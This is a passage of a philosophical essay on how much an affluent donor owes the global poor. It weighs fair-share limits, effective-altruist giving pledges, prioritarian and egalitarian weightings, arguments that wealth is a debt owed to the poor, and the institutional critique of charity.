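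Thomas Nagel's *Equality and Partiality* (1991) explains why people want such a permission. In Nagel's account, everyone has two standpoints. From the impersonal one, a person sees that her life is one among many and that other people have claims on her. Without this standpoint there would be no morality. She also has a personal standpoint, with her own attachments and plans, and a credible moral theory has to accommodate both. Nagel doubts that any principle can do this at present. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that somebody may be able to reasonably reject any possible principle of aid, because it requires too much from the point of view of the affluent or does too little from that of the destitute.

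This position is more honest than merely announcing a permission, because it involves admitting that people in need have a case. If the donor says that giving up all her projects would fail to respect her as a person, a destitute person can reply that leaving him to starve fails to respect *him* as one. If she says that the money is hers, he can reply that owning it doesn't settle whether she ought to give it away, and ask why he should accept a system of property that leaves her with sixty times as much as he has. Anyone who believes in equal claims owes him an answer that doesn't assume his needs matter less.

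Some philosophers would ask less of the donor by changing the standard for justifying a moral principle. Gerald Gaus held that a principle must give every citizen, by that citizen's own values, sufficient reason to prefer it to having no principle on the subject. Scanlon points out that one person who thinks the poor undeserving could then veto any requirement to help them, and he asks how this respects the people whose need that person dismisses. The objection is decisive for anyone who begins from equal claims, because under Gaus's test a needy person's reasons count only if other people happen to care about them.

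Garrett Cullity offers a better answer, which Noggle summarises. If you could reunite two long-lost sisters by forwarding an email address, kindness would require it. So we have reason to help other people stay alive, and also to help them get friendship, happiness and independence. But we can't have a duty to help people get things that it would be wrong for them to have. Cullity concludes that it isn't wrong to have these goods, and that morality can't require anyone to give up what she needs to keep them. A recipient could accept this, because it protects the same goods for him. But it protects less of the donor's income than she might hope, since friendship rarely depends on hundred-dollar dinners. If she can live cheerfully on $40,000, the argument gives her little reason to keep the other $20,000.

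Scanlon defends a permission by considering what it would be like to live under a principle, whereas Ashford's reasoning compares the burdens of single acts. Derek Parfit objected that, on Scanlon's theory, a man named Grey would have to give one of his organs to a man named White, because Grey would lose a few years of life and White would gain many more. Scanlon answers that such a principle would also apply to White, who could keep the organ only until someone came along who would benefit from it even more. Everyone has strong reason to want secure possession of their own body, and the right to demand other people's organs is worth less if you may have to pass them on.

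This is convincing about kidneys, but it applies poorly to malaria nets. A child who survives malaria doesn't have to give up her survival for the next child. Scanlon sees that the effect is missing from some cases, including the pond, where a right to rescue keeps its full value even though everyone else has it too. He also argues that each person is both a possible giver and a possible receiver, and so has reasons both to limit demands and to want help. This is true in principle of a man who lives on $1,000 a year, but in practice he will spend his life as a receiver, and freedom from other people's demands is worth very little to him.

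Scanlon concludes that his theory avoids a general duty to give whenever someone else would gain more, but still allows specific duties of aid that may be quite demanding. He also admits that although it seems obvious that Grey may keep his organ, the balance of reasons that is supposed to explain this is far from obvious.

### Murphy's fair share

Another kind of limit depends on what other donors do. Murphy (2000) argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* that complaints about the size of moral demands do little more than defend the status quo. He objects instead that utilitarianism makes people who comply take on the shares of people who don't. He sees helping others as a collective responsibility that requires no one to lose more than she would if everyone complied.

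Suppose that full compliance would cost each affluent person $1,500 a year. On Murphy's view, a donor then owes $1,500 whether everyone else gives or nobody does. The limit on her sacrifice varies with the size of the need. If full compliance in a catastrophe would cost each person $30,000, she would owe $30,000. Murphy can therefore explain where his figure comes from, which most moderates can't do for theirs.

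In 1972, Singer considered a simple form of the idea, that he need not give more than £5 because there would be enough for the refugees if everyone in his circumstances gave that much. He answers that this follows only if everyone actually gives £5, and they won't, so by giving more he will prevent suffering that would otherwise happen. He also considers the opposite worry, that if everyone gave as much as they could, as he advises, the refugees would get more than they could use. That would happen only if people misjudged what others were giving, since anyone who knew that enough money was coming would have no duty to add to it.

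Unger gave a similar reply when Martha Nussbaum asked what would happen if everyone followed his advice and Oxfam in effect ran the world. McMahan, who helped write the reply, recalls that they had addressed the advice to individuals in a world where most affluent people give next to nothing. Both replies show that a person's circumstances include what other people do. They don't refute Murphy, who accepts that further gifts would do good but thinks it unfair to require them.

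The hardest test for Murphy's view is a case in Horton's (2011) *Fairness and Fair Shares*, in which two passers-by, Jane and John, find two children drowning. Each could easily save one child and has a duty to do so. Jane saves a child, but John walks away. If Jane never has to do more than her share, she may let the second child drown, and Murphy accepts this conclusion. In a larger version by Richard Arneson, a hundred people are drowning near a hundred bystanders, each with a life preserver to throw, and ninety-nine of the bystanders do nothing. On Murphy's principle, the last bystander may throw one life preserver and then leave.

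Almost nobody will accept these verdicts, because the second child has the same claim to rescue as the first. Jane has a legitimate complaint against John, but the second child did nothing to shift his burden onto her. The case also gives some support to White, who denies that critics can save the demandingness objection by appealing to the fairness of the sacrifice instead of its size.

Horton thinks Murphy was wrong to treat fairness as an absolute limit. Murphy had hesitated to call the extra burden unfair, since a maximising principle imposes the same requirement on everyone. Horton replies with the example of a prisoner who agrees to a month of extra work in return for extra rations. When the month ends, the warden tells him he must work another month before he gets them. The warden can't defend himself by saying that he cheats every prisoner in the same way. Similarly, it is unfair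 to make Jane do John's share even if the rule applies to everybody. But unfairness comes in degrees, and other considerations can outweigh it. They clearly do when the extra burden is wet clothes and the benefit is a life, but they may not when the burden is very heavy.

| View | The donor owes this if everyone gives | The donor owes this if nobody else gives |
|---|---|---|
| Singer, strong version | $1,500 | About $35,000 |
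| Murphy | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Horton | $1,500 | Probably more than $1,500, with no exact figure |

Horton's view fits most people's judgments best, but it doesn't specify how much the donor should give. After she has given $1,500, another $5,000 might save a life and would cost her less than a tenth of what she has left. That is a much larger sacrifice than getting her clothes wet, though it would not come close to ruining her.

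Scanlon adds that there are options besides doing your share and doing everyone's. Suppose you often walk past a pond where small children play unsupervised and other passers-by ignore them. You may have to keep pulling children out, but you also have reason to get a fence built or a lifeguard hired, and it would be wrong to take no steps at all. A donor whose colleagues give nothing could try to persuade them or campaign for public aid. Singer also recommends campaigning, but doubts that people who preach without giving will have much effect.

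### Five per cent, ten per cent

People who want to act on these arguments need to know how much to give, even if the arguments don't specify an amount. Singer's essay helped inspire the modern effective giving movement, according to Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*. Singer asks financially comfortable people to give 5% of their income, the lowest rate on a public scale that rises for the very rich. People who sign Giving What We Can's 10% Pledge promise at least a tenth of their income, usually until they retire, to the organisations they think will do the most good with it. For the donor, that is $6,000 a year, twice what Singer asks.

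Many of the people who sign are effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence to work out how to help others most and then tries to do it. Berkey, in *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism*, cites a survey in which 56% of them called themselves utilitarians and another 13% accepted some other form of consequentialism. But he denies that the movement is utilitarianism by another name. He finds three commitments at its core:

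- People's needs and interests give the rest of us strong reasons to act.
- Everyone's needs and interests matter equally, wherever they live.
- We should choose how to help on the basis of the best available evidence.

Someone who believes in rights, or who gives priority to the worst off, can accept all three. Whether they imply a *duty* to give is more controversial. Theron Pummer has defended a conditional duty. It may not be wrong to give nothing, but if you do give, it is wrong to choose a much less effective charity when the better one would cost you no more. Berkey thinks this is too weak, because it would leave effective altruists with no grounds to criticise a rich person who spends everything on luxuries, and they do criticise such people. He argues that anyone who takes the equal importance of other people's interests seriously must accept an unconditional duty to give something.

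Berkey doesn't say how much a serious commitment to everyone's equal importance requires. A multimillionaire who gives away 0.1% of her income falls short, however carefully she chooses the charity. Beyond that, Berkey asks whether a person could plausibly claim to have built this commitment into the rest of her life. This leaves room for personal projects and for special duties to family and friends.

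Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, makes a weaker claim. He calls the movement's underlying view "beneficentrism", the belief that promoting the general welfare is deeply important and should be among a person's central projects. This view does not require a person to give all their resources. Chappell claims only that adopting the project is morally better than not adopting it, not that anyone is obligated to do so. Even acts beyond duty can be better or worse, so a donor who owes nothing more still has reason to choose the charity that does the most good. But he thinks it may be reasonable to criticise a comparatively wealthy person who gives nothing.

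Noggle's own solution to the moderate's problem is that we have a duty to make other people's welfare one of our fundamental aims, which binds us without fixing how much we must do. A woman who aims to restore her old bungalow doesn't spend every spare hour on it, and may stop for months when her job is exhausting. But if she has the time and money and never works on it, we stop believing that she cares about the house. Similarly, no single dinner shows that the donor is indifferent to strangers, but twenty years of dinners without any donations would.

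A numerical standard is useful to someone with an aim like this, because vague aims are easy to postpone. A flat percentage is also arguably fair. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, giving up a tenth lowers everyone's well-being by the same 0.105 units, whether they live on $30,000 or $3 million. Someone who believes in shared burdens can therefore defend a flat percentage on principle, but not ten per cent in particular, since a twentieth or a fifth would spread the sacrifice just as evenly. Murphy would set the level at what each person would have to give if everyone complied, and on the figures above a signer gives four times her fair share.

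Whether the standard is principled or tactical therefore depends on who holds it. If the donor thinks giving a tenth is enough to take other people's claims seriously, then $6,000 a year fulfills her duty, and she should still accept that figure even if she learned that the public would happily give 20%. But Singer's 5% is only what he thinks it useful to ask, so he would have good reason to raise his scale if people became willing to give more.

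People might well become willing to give more, because standards affect what they find reasonable. Singer observed in 1972 that in a society where a rich man who gives 5% of his income is considered very generous, a proposal to give half will sound absurd. In a society that thought nobody should have more than enough while others had too little, the same proposal might seem narrow-minded. He added that the risk of asking too much affects only what we should require of others, not what we ought to do. A donor who agrees with him can sign a pledge to give a tenth and recommend it to her colleagues, but their reluctance to give more doesn't excuse her from giving more.

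## Correcting inequity

A donor who asks how much she must give usually assumes that the money is fairly hers. Many people would say that the gap between her $60,000 and a recipient's $1,000 is an inequity, meaning an unfair inequality, and that someone ought to correct it. If they are right, she may owe part of her income as a borrower owes a debt, and it would be odd to object that repaying it is too demanding. But people want to correct inequality for different reasons, and only some of those reasons imply that she has such a debt.

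A popular cartoon makes the reasons for correcting inequity hard to tell apart. Three children of different heights are trying to watch a baseball game over a fence. If each stands on one box, the shortest can't see, but if the tallest gives his box to the shortest, all three can. Heath (2025), in *Why philosophers hate that ‘equity’ meme*, complains that students treat the picture as an uncontroversial definition of equity and a decisive refutation of equality. But almost any theory would support moving the box, because the tall child doesn't need it, the child who gets it is the worst off, and all three end up with the same view. Cases are harder when these reasons conflict.

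### Three reasons to move money

Utilitarianism supports redistribution because a given sum does more good for people who have little. Smith calls it the foundation of redistribution. He imagines dividing a billion of Elon Musk's dollars among 10,000 people, which gives each of them $100,000 and takes only a thousandth of Musk's wealth. If well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, Musk loses 0.001 units of well-being, while a recipient who started with $100,000 gains 0.693.

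This is a reason to distribute money more equally, but it supports distributing well-being more equally only when the two go together. Smith raises the old problem of the utility monster, a greedy person who gets more and more of what he wants and is never satisfied, while everyone else lives on the edge of starvation. If he gains more from each dollar than they would, total well-being is highest when he gets it. Disability is a more realistic case. Gabriel, in *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*, points out that people with physical disabilities often get less well-being from the same resources, so someone who cares only about total well-being will tend to pass them over.

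Priority is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Equality is the view that it is unfair, and therefore bad in itself, for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. Suppose two people can have well-being levels of 10 and 2, or of 7 and 4. The table adds a third possibility, in which both have 2. It represents priority with square roots, which make each extra unit count for less the more a person already has.

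| Well-being levels | Sum | Sum of square roots | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 2 | 12 | 4.58 | 8 |
| 7 and 4 | 11 | 4.65 | 3 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 2.83 | 0 |

A utilitarian prefers 10 and 2, because the sum is higher. A prioritarian prefers 7 and 4, because raising the worse-off person from 2 to 4 adds 0.59 to the sum of the square roots, while lowering the other person from 10 to 7 subtracts only 0.52. Someone who cared only about the gap would choose 2 and 2, although it makes one person much worse off than in either alternative and benefits nobody.

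Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. Joshi (2026), in *Socialism and the Harrison Bergeron Problem*, presses a version of it using Kurt Vonnegut's story about a future America where everyone is equal in every way. The government makes a clever man wear a radio in his ear that sends out a sharp noise every twenty seconds or so, to stop him from taking unfair advantage of his brain. Joshi thinks the socialist ideal of equal opportunity seems to entail something like this. Most egalitarians would answer that equality is only one of the things they value, and that they would not handicap people to achieve it. A prioritarian doesn't need this answer, because her view gives her no reason to make anyone worse off unless someone else gains.

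The two views also differ when everyone's life improves. If we add 2 to every level in the first two rows, the choice is between levels of 12 and 4 and levels of 9 and 6. The gaps are still 8 and 3, so an egalitarian has the same preference as before. But the square roots add up to 5.46 and 5.45, so the prioritarian now prefers the first outcome. She cares how badly off people are in absolute terms, and the worse-off person no longer needs help so urgently. She must therefore know where zero is on the scale of well-being, which a utilitarian comparing two outcomes for the same people doesn't have to know. The idea of priority also doesn't determine whether to use the square root or a curve that favours the worse off more strongly.

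These figures have to be levels of well-being, not income. If they were incomes, a utilitarian might take the square roots too, because extra money does less good for people who already have a lot. People who argue about inequality often confuse these two uses of square roots.

### How much a utilitarian can accept

In one of Gabriel's two cases, a donor can divide money between two equally needy villages in different countries, or give it all to one and do slightly more good overall. The villages know nothing of each other, so neither would resent or dominate the other. Without these usual side effects of inequality, a utilitarian has no reason to divide the money. Gabriel uses the case to show the appeal of equality, but a prioritarian might divide the money too. If both villages start at a welfare level of 2, and the donor can raise both to 5 or only one to 9, the equal split has a lower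 total but a higher sum of square roots, which is one way to give more weight to the worse off.

In the other case, one programme lifts literate men in cities out of poverty. Another works with illiterate widows and disabled people in the countryside, who are poorer and harder to help. Suppose both programmes reach the same number of people, the men start at 4 and gain 3, and the others start at 1 and gain 2. A utilitarian funds the men. With square roots, each man's gain is worth 0.65 and each of the others' gains is worth 0.73. Gabriel reports that donors to microfinance face this choice, and he worries that a donor who repeatedly makes the utilitarian choice will systematically neglect the people at the very bottom.

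A utilitarian can accommodate much of this. She already wants to move money to the poor. She can count as harms the resentment, domination and damage to public goods that inequality brings. She can also adopt Gabriel's suggestion of using equality and priority to break ties, since estimates of a charity's effects always contain some error and more equal shares tend to have good effects. She might give extra weight to the poorest as a rule of thumb if she thinks researchers usually underestimate what those people gain.

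A utilitarian can't give a unit of well-being more weight when it goes to someone worse off, because she must weigh everyone's well-being equally. A prioritarian does give it more weight, but she still judges acts by their consequences for people's lives and still adds up the value of those consequences, so she has changed less of the theory than it may seem. An egalitarian changes more, because she makes the value of an outcome depend on how people compare with each other, and adding up a separate value for each life can't capture that.

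Gabriel also considers the reply that equality and priority matter for governments but not for private donors. He thinks this reply risks alienating people who want to give effectively and also care about fairness, and that it assumes a view of personal morality that may be mistaken. I find the second objection stronger. If it is unfair for people to be worse off because of the village they were born in, it is hard to see why only governments would have reason to care.

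Liberties' *Money, Justice, and Effective Altruism* opens with Mill's 1861 remark that the idea of justice had always been one of the strongest obstacles to accepting utility as the standard of right and wrong. Mill answered that following rules of justice is enormously useful because they protect interests nobody can do without, above all security. This explains why a utilitarian should be slow to break such rules, but it doesn't make an unfair share wrong in itself.

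None of this helps much if someone finds utilitarianism too demanding. If the donor is the person at 10, a utilitarian would tell her to stay there, since she would lose 3 units to give somebody else 2, but a prioritarian would tell her to go down to 7. In the cash example, utilitarians and prioritarians agree. If she has $2,000 and gives $1,000 to a person who has $1,000, they change places, and no impartial weighting can count that as an improvement. So a prioritarian would also tell her to stop giving when she has $2,000 left, and the need to keep her job would again limit her to giving about $35,000 a year.

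### Giving back what was never yours

Suppose you buy a bicycle from a stranger and later learn that he had stolen it. Returning it may upset you a great deal, but nobody would say that the owner is asking you to be generous. If the donor's income is like the bicycle, the demandingness objection starts from the wrong place:

1. A moral theory asks for a sacrifice only when it asks people to give up something they are entitled to keep.
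2. The affluent are not entitled to everything they have, because they hold more than their fair share or benefit from institutions that harm the poor.
3. So a theory that tells them to hand over the excess asks for no sacrifice, and can't be too demanding on that account.

A critic who wants to resist the conclusion has to defend the donor's claim to the money, not just point to how much she would lose. Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel make a related argument about tax in *The Myth of Ownership* (2002). Nobody would have the pre-tax income they call "theirs" without a legal system that taxes pay for, so in Murphy and Nagel's view, pre-tax income can't be the baseline for judging whether a tax is fair.

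Berkey (2023), in *Effective Altruism, Global Justice, and Individual Obligations*, argues that nearly every theory of justice finds people in severe poverty unjustly disadvantaged. Philosophers who think borders have no fundamental moral importance reach that conclusion easily. Those who think states owe far more to their own citizens usually still accept that everyone is entitled to enough to meet basic needs. Libertarians can reach it too, because if freedom of movement is a basic right, every country that closes its border violates the rights of poor people who would otherwise move there and earn more. Berkey concludes that those who gain from injustice are obligated to make at least some sacrifices for those who lose by it, and he bases this obligation on what the poor are owed.

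Thomas Pogge's *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) makes the strongest charge, that the citizens of rich countries are harming the global poor by upholding international rules that foreseeably keep them in poverty, when fairer rules are feasible. This matters because most people think the duty not to harm others is much stricter than the duty to help them. For example, other countries treat whoever controls a state, however he came to power, as entitled to sell its oil and borrow in its name. This gives ambitious officers a reason to stage a coup and dictators the money to stay in office, and it leaves later governments with the debts. Pogge also objects to trade rules that rich countries wrote to suit themselves.

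Crary (2021), in *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, cites a wider version of the charge from feminist, ecological and Marxist writers. They argue that the wealth of the global North depends on treating nature, women's unpaid work at home, and the subsistence and care work of marginalised people everywhere as free resources. Crary complains that effective altruists don't ask why their audience has money to spare, and instead tell a paternalistic story about benefactors.

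### Responsibility, entitlement and the size of the debt

The donor can reply that she didn't cause the harm, since she never negotiated a trade agreement or lent money to a general. Pogge would say that citizens of a democracy share responsibility for what their government does in their name, and that people who can't change the rules can still compensate for their part in the harm. The donor can also reply that poor countries are poor because of bad domestic government, since some have grown rich under the same global rules. Pogge answers that students in the same class also learn different amounts, which doesn't show that the teacher makes no difference.

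Mathias Risse argued in 2005 that the global order has on the whole helped the poor, because people live longer and a smaller share of them are destitute than two centuries ago. Pogge thinks the present order should be compared with a fairer one that the world could have had. This seems right as a general point about harm, since a factory that poisons a river less than it used to still harms the people downstream. But Pogge then has to show what the fairer rules would have achieved, which is much harder to establish than the effect of a malaria net.

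It is also not obvious that the donor benefits. A tariff that shuts out cheap sugar from a poor country enriches sugar growers at home but makes her pay more for sugar, so the policy harms her too, though only mildly.

She might also defend her claim to her salary by saying that she earned it by honest work for a willing employer. Berkey's point about libertarians weakens this defence, because even libertarianism, which gives property the strongest protection, requires people to correct past violations of rights. But it doesn't follow that she in particular must return the money. If the injustice is that her country won't let a man in to look for work, the obvious remedy is to let him in. She may owe it to him to vote for that, and perhaps owe him some compensation for his lost wages, without owing him a particular share of her pay.

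Even if she is a debtor, she needs to know how much she owes, and that varies enormously with the account of the injustice. Gabriel quotes estimates that trade protection costs people in the poorest countries about $100 billion a year and illicit financial flows another $25 billion. Pogge proposed a fund of about 1% of the world's income to end severe poverty. In the earlier example of ten million taxpayers and twenty million poor people, equal shares would be $20,667 each.

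| What justice requires of the donor | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| A per-person share of those losses, divided among 1.2 billion people in rich countries | About $100 |
| One per cent of her income | $600 |
| Everything above an equal share | $39,333 |

On the first account, she owes the world's poor the price of one of her dinners. On the last, she owes more than the $35,000 that a maximising utilitarian would ask of her, at least if equal shares were possible without anybody working less. So calling the money a debt doesn't by itself favour either side. She can't object to paying what she owes on the ground that it is a sacrifice, but that objection is as strong as before against giving anything more.

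A debt may also differ from a duty to help when other people fail to do their part. If she owes $600 and her colleagues default on their debts, she doesn't ordinarily have to pay their share. The exception is joint liability, as when three people rob a shop, two disappear, and a court makes the third repay everything. Someone who thinks rich countries jointly harm the poor could say that their citizens are liable in this way, but this is hard to believe of citizens who voted against the policies.

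The argument's first premise is also questionable. Returning the bicycle still makes you worse off, and a critic may count any loss of well-being as a demand, whoever owned what was lost. Sobel would ask why the critic counts the donor's loss and ignores the poor person's. A utilitarian can use the repayment argument against critics who believe in property, but she can't base her own view on it. She thinks nobody has a claim to any share until she knows which distribution does the most good, so she can't start from a fair share to work out what the donor owes.

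### Cohen's question

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen addressed people who already agree that inequality is unjust. His book *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000) asks how well-off egalitarians who live in unequal societies, including Cohen himself, can justify keeping their money.

One answer he considers is that a single gift is a drop in the ocean. How good this answer is depends on what the egalitarian objects to. If she minds that poor people's lives go badly, a gift still improves some of those lives, however many others remain poor. If she minds living in a society divided into rich and poor, her gift leaves that division almost unchanged. The answer is therefore available to someone who values equality in itself, but not to someone who cares about giving priority to the worse off or about total well-being.

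Another answer is that equality is the government's job. This has some merit, because governments can do what individuals can't. But suppose the donor supports a tax that would take $20,000 from her, and it doesn't pass. She has already said that she shouldn't keep the money. She needs a reason to think this changes when the legislature rejects the tax.

Nagel suggested, in an argument Cohen discusses, that it may be fair to tax people automatically and yet unreasonable to insist that they give the same amount voluntarily, because the voluntary decision is so much harder. A person who gives voluntarily also has to live on less than her friends and neighbours, which she would not have to do under the tax. The difficulty of deciding seems a weak excuse, since a standing order needs only one decision. Having less than her friends is a better reason to give less than $20,000, but not to give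 nothing.

Cohen also thought that egalitarian principles apply to people's daily choices as well as to laws. Economists often defend lower taxes on high earners by saying that they would otherwise work less, leaving everyone worse off. Cohen compares this with an argument for paying a kidnapper. Children should be with their parents, and this child will be returned only if the parents pay, so they should pay. The argument may be sound, but the kidnapper can't decently offer it, because he makes the second premise true. A high earner who says that she will work less if taxes rise is in a similar position. In the earlier table of tax rates, a 60% tax did less good than a 40% tax only because people chose to earn less, and taxpayers who cared enough about the poor would not have made that choice. This criticism applies more to people who prefer leisure than to people who are exhausted, a distinction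 that a utilitarian should welcome.

### The institutional critique

If poverty is an injustice, giving money to charity may look like the wrong response. Critics of effective altruism say its followers relieve the effects of poverty but leave alone the institutions that cause it. Philosophers call this the institutional critique.

Gabriel's version is sympathetic. He argues that the changes that would do most for the poor are often political, and that the sums at stake in trade and finance are so large that campaigning might be the best use of money even if it had only a small chance of success. He worries that effective altruists overlook this because they prefer evidence from randomised trials, which researchers can run on bed nets and medicines but not on national campaigns. He also doubts that a movement that keeps switching to the best current opportunity can win political fights. Abolitionists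 and civil rights campaigners stuck to a single goal for decades, learning their subject and earning trust, so they were ready when an opening came.

Crary thinks better methods wouldn't help, because she rejects the idea that someone could work out what does the "most good" from no particular standpoint. In her view, acting rightly sometimes means promoting people's well-being and sometimes means giving them what they are owed. In the second case, she denies that the well-being forgone makes the world worse. Her evidence comes mainly from animal charities. In 2019, one evaluator recommended eight organisations working on farmed animals, six of which mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming. Crary fears that such work may strengthen the industry, although she accepts that it lessens the pain of many animals and might even hasten the industry's end.

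Rubenstein, in *The Lessons of Effective Altruism*, objects less to the preference for measurable results than to a habit of seeing the world in terms of needs and welfare instead of power, exploitation and oppression. But she doesn't think funding more campaigns would correct that habit. Outsiders who pay for political advocacy can distort local priorities or interfere where they have no democratic standing. An American law requires companies to show that minerals they import from the region around the Democratic Republic of the Congo don't finance armed groups. American and Congolese activists say the law has done little to stop the fighting and has made life much worse for miners.

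Berkey's reply starts from one of the least controversial requirements of justice, that everyone have enough to meet their basic needs. This is a requirement about outcomes, like a promise to be at the airport at four, and it comes closer to being met whenever more people have enough. If rich people gave so much that half of those in severe poverty escaped it, the world would plainly be less unjust, even if no law had changed. Berkey adds that if only institutions can be just or unjust, it would be perverse to put justice first when something else would do more for the people justice is supposed to protect.

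He has three further answers to critics who want political action instead:

- Most political action doesn't compete with giving. A person can go to protests, write to her representatives and still donate a tenth of her income.
- If good evidence showed that political action did more for the poor, effective altruists' own principles would tell them to do that.
- Where money must go to one or the other, what a contribution to politics achieves depends on how many other people contribute, and it may achieve nothing if few do.

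These answers defeat the claim that giving does nothing about injustice. They don't fully answer Crary, who would deny that the question of which option does more for the poor has the kind of answer Berkey wants. Her position has its own difficulty, though, because people who organise against an unjust system also have limited money, and they can hardly decide which campaign to spend it on without some view about what is likely to work.

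In *Effective Justice*, Roger Crisp and Theron Pummer (2020) suggest, as a compromise, a sister movement to effective altruism that would use the same careful methods to promote justice instead of well-being. Berkey thinks this concedes too much, because it allows critics to say that saving the lives of the very poor is a distraction from justice. He also repeats his complaint about effective altruists who recognise no unconditional duty to give, and adds that their view is incompatible with taking global injustice seriously.

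### Nets or a campaign

A donor might accept all this, settle on giving $35,000 a year, and still not know whether to buy nets or support a campaign for fairer trade. How she uses utilitarianism can affect this choice even though it doesn't affect the amount.

Suppose a $50 million campaign might end trade barriers that cost poor countries $100 billion a year, and count only the first year of gains. If the campaign raises the chance of success by one percentage point, each dollar a donor gives is worth an expected $20 to people in those countries. If it raises the chance by a hundredth of a point, each dollar is worth 20 cents, and she would do better to hand out cash. The break-even increase is a twentieth of a point, or more if bed nets do more good than cash. She could not learn from any trial whether the campaign exceeds that threshold.

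A programmatic utilitarian must put in a number anyway. If she accepts only measured effects, she will buy nets every year. If she uses her best guess, small changes in it can move all her money to the campaign one year and back to nets the next. *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, which discusses a collection that Crary co-edited, notes that effective altruists can't dismiss attempts at radical change merely because they will probably fail. Effective altruists who work on the far future already support projects that only slightly raise the chance of a good outcome. Revolutionaries recommend the same kind of gamble, though effective altruists can point out how badly revolutions may go.

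A donor who uses utilitarianism as a background standard doesn't have to repeat the estimate. She could pick trade reform, learn about it, and support it for twenty years, as the abolitionists did with their cause. If she applies the standard to institutions first, she has a further reason to support reform, because her gift helps bring about the rules that would do the most good. But someone who uses the theory only to rank her options has to estimate what each would achieve before she can use it.

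In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, Broi supports the view that the disagreement is about method. He advises critics to leave the movement's principles alone and examine its researchers' assumptions, such as diminishing returns, the idea that each extra dollar spent on a problem does less than the one before. That assumption is reasonable for bed nets, since charities can start with the places where malaria is worst. But a campaign that needs 51 votes may achieve nothing until it wins the last one, and a researcher who assumed diminishing returns would advise donors to stop funding it just before then.

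So the programme and the framework can recommend different gifts, but the difference comes from what each donor treats as good enough evidence. A careful calculator could estimate the value of sticking with one cause and choose the same campaign. Sticking with one cause also has a serious disadvantage in politics. A donor who buys nets can check every few years whether fewer children in a district have malaria. A campaign that has gone ten years without a trade agreement may be a waste of money or a year from success, and its supporters will usually believe that it is close to success.
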